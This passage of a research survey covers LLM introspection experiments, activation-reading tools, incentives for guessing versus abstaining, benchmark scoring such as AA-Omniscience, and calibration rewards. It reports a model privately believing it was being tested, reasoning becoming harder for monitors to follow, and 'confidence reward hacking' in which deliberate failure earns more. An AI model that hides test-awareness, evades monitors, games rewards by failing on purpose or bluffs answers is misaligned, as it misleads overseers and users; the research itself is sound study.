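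Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The model usually reported nothing when the injection was too weak, and when it was too strong, the concept took over the reply or made it incoherent. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything, but its reply still showed the effect of the injection. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

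Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that injection makes the model say yes to anything, but the same vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The second was that the model claims a detection only because saying yes lets it talk about the concept. The success rate was still 18% when the prompt let the model talk about any concept after saying no.

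If a model detects 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm, a yes from it is far more informative than a no. When half of the trials contain an injection, a yes raises the probability of one from 50% to 100%, while a no lowers it only to 44%.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations, and not only the text of the conversation, to judge whether an output was its own.

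### How detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, detect and identify injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts and measured detection (saying that there was an injection) separately from identification (naming the concept). To test identification alone, they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let the model fill in what the thought was about.

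Models detected injected concepts best when researchers added them in the middle layers, while identification kept improving towards the late layers. A model's ability to name a concept added near its output is not surprising. Detection is more interesting because the vector for a concept such as bread has no obvious connection with answering "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected.

The mechanism depends on two groups of features. "Gate" features push the model towards answering no and are most active when nothing is injected. "Evidence carrier" features respond to injected concepts and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. Some carriers respond to particular content, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to general aspects of writing, such as interjections. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress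 a default tendency to decline.

Interventions on these features changed the model's answers. When Macar and colleagues held the leading gates at the level they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Identification fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports the idea that the two abilities are largely separate. When they copied the gates' suppressed state into a run without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing a few of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers had little effect, but removing all those linked to the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

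These results also count against the explanation that some concepts lie along a single direction that means "yes". If that were so, a vector and its opposite could not both lead to detection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between the two, once in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the injection both times.

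The ability to tell whether there was an injection appears during post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. To find the stage responsible, Macar and colleagues examined successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish a version from each training stage. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to the same request to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Macar and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned version further in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a negative number means the model reported injections more often when there were none.

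| Version of OLMo | Detection minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Developers' preference training | +9.8 |
| Further training on preferred responses only | −13.5 |
| Further preference training | +14.4 |
| Further preference training, shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Further preference training, reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The comparison between better and worse responses therefore seems essential, although Macar and colleagues do not know why. No single subject area in the training examples was necessary, and each alone produced at least some ability.

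Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a learned reluctance from Gemma, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the change had only made the model more willing to say yes, the two rates should have risen by similar amounts. Both denials and vivid descriptions of inner states can therefore be habits from training.

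### Detection that depends on the prompt

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on a harder version of the task. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. They fixed the text of that first part in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from anything it had written. Any evidence had to come from the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens.

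With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states and summarising Lindsey's findings. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% after one.

The table summarizes the main results. The studies used different models, injection strengths and measures, so the rows are better for seeing the effect of particular changes than for comparing the models' abilities.

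| Model and condition | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting, correct concept required | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after post-training, weaker injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, learned reluctance removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, informative document added | 39.9% | 0.8% |

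The document may not work for the reason its content suggests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts and averaged each one's accuracy on trials with an injection and its accuracy on trials without one. The plain question scored 50.1%, close to chance. The best score, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", combined with meaningless filler text. The informative document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 75.2% to 37.9%. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do in general.

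Qwen's activations contained information about the injection even when it answered "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60 and faded sharply in the final two or three layers.

The model also had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, its answers gave 1.66 bits of information about which concept had been injected, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). It picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time but never picked "cats" or "bread". In the controls, injection barely affected answers to simple factual questions, but it shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general increase in uncertainty.

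### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Singh and colleagues argue that no experiment has yet established introspection in a strong sense. They require that a report depend on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain, and that it come from the model's representation of one of its own representations. A model uses its activations when it classifies a film review as positive, but this would not normally count as introspection.

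They first examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. In one, the labels showed how strongly a model held to a remembered fact when the context contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B got 48% of the labels right. A simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57%, so an outside observer could do at least as well as the model using just the names, perhaps because they indicate how well known the fact is. Likewise, when a model correctly predicts that it will trust its memory of a bridge's date over a web page, it may be relying on how famous the bridge is.

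Singh and colleagues added a condition to Lindsey's experiment in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also often called this prompt an injection. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The reports seem to reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude only that this experiment cannot demonstrate introspection, not that models lack it.

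The two sides agree on much of what the models are doing. Macar and colleagues themselves describe their mechanism as anomaly detection, and Lindsey's criteria allow for a model that detects only that a thought was unusual in its context. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an injection without identifying what was injected, and that they then guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Lederman and Mahowald think such a mechanism is compatible with leading philosophical and psychological theories of introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues think the evidence shows that a model can report an intervention, but does not establish that it monitors its own thinking.

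Behaviour alone can't settle the remaining disagreement. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size would give accurate reports caused by the change they describe, yet Singh and colleagues would not count this as self-monitoring. The gate mechanism is more complex because it combines evidence from many directions, but this does not show that the model represents its internal states as its own.

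These experiments partly answer the objection that self-reports are only learned text. The model learned the words in training, but that alone cannot explain why its answer changes from no to yes after an injection when the prompt is the same. The objection still applies to any claim the experiments do not test. For example, when Claude adds that a thought "feels artificially prominent", Lindsey cautions that the remark may be invented.

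A broader definition would make introspection easier to establish. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) follows philosophers who reject the idea that a mind has immediate knowledge of itself and who give less weight to privileged access. On such a view, a model that inferred something about its own state from its earlier output might count as introspecting, though Lindsey's criteria exclude this. The definition matters less to someone deciding whether to believe a particular report. The injection experiments support trust in one narrow kind of report, that something unusual has happened, and they used an artificial signal to produce it. They did not test whether a model can tell if it is guessing a date or recalling it.

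### Reading activations from the outside

Researchers can check a model's self-reports by translating its activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of the model. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions.

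Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the activations indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A language model writes each description, so a plausible sentence could contain details that the activations do not support.

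The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives simpler output. It uses a fixed calculation at each layer to list the concepts the model represents in that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as a fact it has worked out but not written down. They describe the results as preliminary.

These tools are becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider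 them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

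## Answering, declining and the incentive to guess

Once a model has estimated how likely its answer is to be right, it has to decide whether to give that answer. How high the likelihood should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A tourist who hears the wrong opening date for a bridge is barely affected, but an engineer who relies on the wrong load limit could cause a collapse.

### The threshold for answering

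Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is above zero when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). A tester who wants models to answer only above a threshold *t* can therefore set the penalty at *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score then becomes

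*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model that gives 1932 as the bridge's opening date and has a 60% chance of being right, the rule works out as follows.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering "1932" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
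| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes this scoring for tests of language models. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The rule is less demanding than the Brier score because a model's confidence only has to be on the correct side of the threshold.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

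Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes, because at least one answer has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. If grading counts only correct answers, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 70. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the first still scores 60 but the second drops to 40.

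Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. Under the rubric of the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response containing invented details. Several of the tests use a language model as the grader, which may accept a confident bluff. A developer who chooses training methods by their scores on such tests will tend to produce a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

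Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the confidence threshold in their instructions. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the size of that penalty. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by declining whenever its chance of being right falls below it. They call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

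### False statements before any test

Test scores can explain why guessing survives post-training, but models make up facts before that stage too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a model trained only to predict text will produce some false statements even if its training data contains no errors. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from general rules. It does not cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

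The argument uses a result that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the share of facts in new text that the model has never seen. If 20% of the facts in the training data appear once, about 20% of the facts in new text will be unfamiliar. A model that predicts text well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to unfamiliar statements. But it can't tell which of them are true, and the plausible false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so the unfamiliar statements it writes will almost always be false.

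In its simplest form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of *n* training documents:

false-statement rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (true facts / possible false statements) − 7/√*n*

The third term is tiny for claims about who ate what, where and why, because they can be wrong in so many ways. It is large for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees nothing when only 20% of birthdays appear once. Kalai and colleagues' later version is tighter, and it also allows for questions and for "I don't know" in the training data:

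error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ is the miscalibration. With *s* = 0.2, *E* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

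*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that anyone with access to the training data could estimate a well-calibrated model's minimum error rate by counting. This bound also depends on assumptions about how true facts are distributed among the possible ones. According to *Innovation* (2026), dropping one of these assumptions makes an error term grow with the size of the training data, so the original bound no longer guarantees any minimum error rate once the training data is large enough.

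"Calibration" here means that the statements a model generates with a certain probability appear about that often in real text. It is unrelated to the confidence the model states. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no errors, and its stated confidence could be perfect, but it would be badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense because it would imitate ordinary writing poorly. Kalai and colleagues use this example against the common claim that hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, are inevitable. The theorem applies to models that imitate text, and post-training can move a model away from imitation.

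The theorem also doesn't explain every invented fact. The titles of published articles usually appear many times on the web, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. When models do, there must be another cause, perhaps limited capacity.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Besides tests, human raters' preference for confident answers encourages models to guess, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues. That preference would still shape post-training if every benchmark penalized wrong answers.

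Kalai and colleagues argue that the field needs to change its main tests, not just add a separate one for hallucination, because a few such tests would have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing. Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess either, since those tests still reward guessing when a search fails to settle the question.

They concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date off by one year counts the same as one off by a century, and a useful partial answer may get no credit. They argue that three categories are still better than two. They also accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because how much harm an error does depends on the user and the task.

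For some tasks, it is reasonable not to penalize wrong answers. A programmer who can run a test suite loses little by trying a doubtful fix. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its *AA-Omniscience* test (2025), it argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in work such as coding new features. Kalai and colleagues want confidence targets in coding tests as well, which makes more sense for code that nobody will check.

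### A test that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, which had 6,000 questions at launch. They cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Models answer from memory, without tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model grades each response as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). The two main measures are

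net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so *t*/(1 − *t*) = 1 and the threshold is one half. The prompt does not include this information. A model that declines at 60% confidence because of the warning scores lower on average than if it had answered, so the score depends partly on whether the model's caution happens to match the penalty.

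In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold for answering to one third.

Scores rose steeply over the following year. Just before the questions were revised in October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and left 3,000. Most models score lower on the new set, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, meaning it gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get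 right.

The published figures are enough to work out how often several models were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy *x* must satisfy *x* − 0.11(1 − *x*) = 0.54, which means it was right about 59% of the time and wrong about 5%.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
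| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 43 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 43 | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

Fable 5.1's rate of 69% on the revised questions comes from the same kind of calculation. Its net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it got 22% of the questions wrong, which is 69% of the 32% it did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) directly reported a similar rate of 72.6% on the original questions. Both rates cover only the questions the model did not get right. Of its right and wrong answers combined on the revised set, about 24% were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

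The better model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1 it trails 46 to 54, and with a penalty of 3 it trails 2 to roughly 45. The two would tie if a wrong answer lost a little over half the points a right one earns, a confidence threshold of about 35%. This comparison assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if it knew the penalty. Fable 5.1 might decline far more often if it were told to answer only when at least 75% confident, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test that.

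Fable 5.1 also differs from Fable 5 in how readily it answers. It got 1.8 percentage points more of the original questions right and 1.8 points more wrong, so its net score was unchanged. Anthropic describes the same change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. On questions it must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines less often and gives more right and more wrong answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

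A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can reach one by declining nearly everything it does not know, however little it knows. Before the revision, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The differences between developers are more informative. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, although their developers faced the same public tests. A developer can therefore resist the incentive to guess.

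Artificial Analysis has since brought the penalty into its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This goes some way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but unlike the simple net score, which always rewards a right answer, the combined score can fall when a model replaces a refusal with a right answer. For example, a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 refusals gets 8.36 points towards the index. If it turns one refusal into a right answer, its accuracy rises, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31 questions it did not get right, and its points fall to 8.35.

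### Questions that no one could answer

Another reason to decline is that a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model only has to notice that the weight is missing to know that any single figure is almost certain to be wrong, and declining to give one is then best under nearly any penalty for wrong answers.

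AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details, unclear intentions, outdated information or answers that depend on personal opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, points out the problem or asks for clarification. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

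The 20 models in the study had almost perfect abstention recall on a set of questions with unknown answers, but near-zero recall on medical cases with missing information. Larger models were hardly better, even when Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. Higher accuracy did not reliably help either, since more accurate models abstained more on incomplete school mathematics problems but less on questions about events after their training.

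Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention recall fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had targeted. The models often invented missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

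The successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, help locate the cause. Training on example responses and on preferences mostly improved abstention, though not for questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention. This fits the argument about incentives well, because that stage rewards correct solutions and gives a model no obvious reason to notice when a problem has no solution.

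The reasoning models often expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information. So at least part of the failure is in control rather than monitoring. Telling models when to abstain improved recall without causing many more unnecessary refusals, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

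Their comparison of reasoning training used two open models from early 2025 and limited them to 4,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. Current models reason for much longer and may have been trained on such questions. The result shows that reasoning training can make models worse at abstaining, but it is weak evidence about how today's leading models behave.

### Saying why an answer is uncertain

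"I don't know" is often a poor response even when the model is right not to answer. The model should ask the dog's owner for the dog's weight, because a web search can't supply it. If the model can't recall the bridge's opening date, a search may help, but asking the user would waste time. If the bridge opened to traffic before its official ceremony, each date might have a 50% chance of being the one the user wants. Asking which one they mean could raise that to almost 100%, which research could not do.

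*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a test of whether models can tell if their uncertainty comes from the question (data uncertainty) or from the limits of their own ability (model uncertainty). It has more than 3,500 questions from six existing sets, some of which depend on knowledge and others on reasoning. Even the best of the 18 models tested did not reliably tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, and models with high accuracy were not necessarily good at it.

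Goloburda and colleagues found that confidence scores lose much of their value when different kinds of uncertainty are mixed. UA-Bench reports that asking the model to name the kind does not solve the problem. Ren and colleagues created training examples of both kinds and used them to train two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. Both models became better at naming the source of their uncertainty without losing accuracy, so training can teach the distinction, at least in models of this size.

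## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p*, whether it states 5% or 100% confidence. This training therefore doesn't reward the model for reporting doubt, or correct its stated confidence if that drifts upwards.

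### What ordinary post-training does to confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model previously trained only to predict text. Training with the correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When then asked for its confidence, the model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the scores it would get by stating 100% for every answer. ECE had been 0.53 before training, and it fell only because more of the answers were now right. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

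Preference training also tends to raise confidence. It does not tie the probability of the preferred response to the chance that the response is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one explanation, "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates on the preferred answer and ignores others that may be correct.

Training on example answers creates a different incentive, which is to match how often each answer occurs. If 60% of the examples of some kind have one answer and 40% another, a model predicts them best by giving the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in different ways. Imitating the examples produced well-calibrated confidence, while preference training and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The rejected responses used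 in preference training were random wrong labels or empty text, so the harm came from the training method and not from human raters preferring confident answers.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model throughout post-training and found that the probabilities for its first token became more concentrated at every stage, including the imitation stage. This doesn't necessarily contradict Xie and colleagues, because more concentrated probabilities are a problem only if accuracy fails to keep up.

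Assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's confidence can be useful before it reasons and unreliable afterwards, or the reverse. When a model was trained on a teacher's scores of the model's own outputs, its confidence in finished solutions tended to be higher for wrong ones, so keeping only the solutions it was most confident in made the results worse.

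### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence, while a wrong answer earns −1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

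E[*R*] = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

An honest report therefore earns *p*² on average, and any other report earns less. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it gives 1932 a 60% chance and 1934 a 30% chance. Answering 1932 earns an average of 0.36 with 60% confidence and 0.20 with 100% confidence. Answering 1934 with an honest 30% earns an average of 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

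The table shows the results of training on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The right-hand columns are averages over six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
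| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and did not lower it elsewhere. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence in general. The Brier score was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with RLCR, but a model with the same accuracy as RLCR that stated 62.1% confidence for every answer would score 0.235. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned, to some extent, to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE on other questions was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

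The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics gave less favourable results on other subjects. On mathematics, RLCR matched the correctness reward in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, its ECE was 0.25, against 0.49 for the correctness reward, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Damani and colleagues also tried using 500 examples to teach the model to analyse its uncertainty before the reinforcement learning. This lowered ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it knew.

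### When a deliberate error earns more

The balance between the two parts of the reward is delicate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied what happens when it is wrong. If the Brier penalty has a weight of *k*, an honest answer earns

*p* − *k* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a developer doubles the penalty (*k* = 2) to make the model more careful, and the model has a 40% chance of solving a problem. If it tries the problem and honestly states 40% confidence, it earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average. If it writes nonsense and states zero confidence, it earns 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence incurs no penalty. Under this reward, deliberate failure earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below one half. Tan, Lin and colleagues call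 this confidence reward hacking. With no reward for correctness, deliberate failure earns more on every problem the model is not certain to solve.

To state when a reward is safe, they write *f*(*c*) for the reward for a right answer at confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. A reward is safe if there is some function *h* such that, for every confidence between 0 and 1,

*f*′(*c*) = (*c* − 1) · *h*(*c*) and *g*′(*c*) = *c* · *h*(*c*), with *h*(*c*) ≤ 0,

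and if, as confidence approaches zero,

*f*(0) ≥ *g*(0)

Under the conditions on the slopes, the expected reward changes with stated confidence at the rate (*c* − *p*) · *h*(*c*). When *h* is below zero, the expected reward rises until *c* reaches *p* and falls after that, so a model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. If *h* is zero everywhere, as with the plain correctness reward, every stated confidence earns the same expected reward, so a reward meant to teach calibration needs a negative *h*.

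Effort to answer correctly never lowers an honest model's expected reward if, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. As the model's chance of success *p* rises, its expected reward changes at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0, so a rate that isn't negative there isn't negative anywhere. For the weighted Brier penalty, *f*(0) is 1 − *k* and *g*(0) is 0, so the condition holds only if *k* is at most 1. RLCR uses *k* = 1, the heaviest penalty that meets the condition.

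RLCR is also closely related to the abstention threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule over many thresholds *t* produces a safe reward. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the average is RLCR's reward, which is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one.

The experiments mostly fit the theory. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training with different rewards on three sets of problems. One is again HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, and the other two are mathematics.

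| Reward | Safe? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | Yes | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | No | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic penalty | No | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier penalty only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

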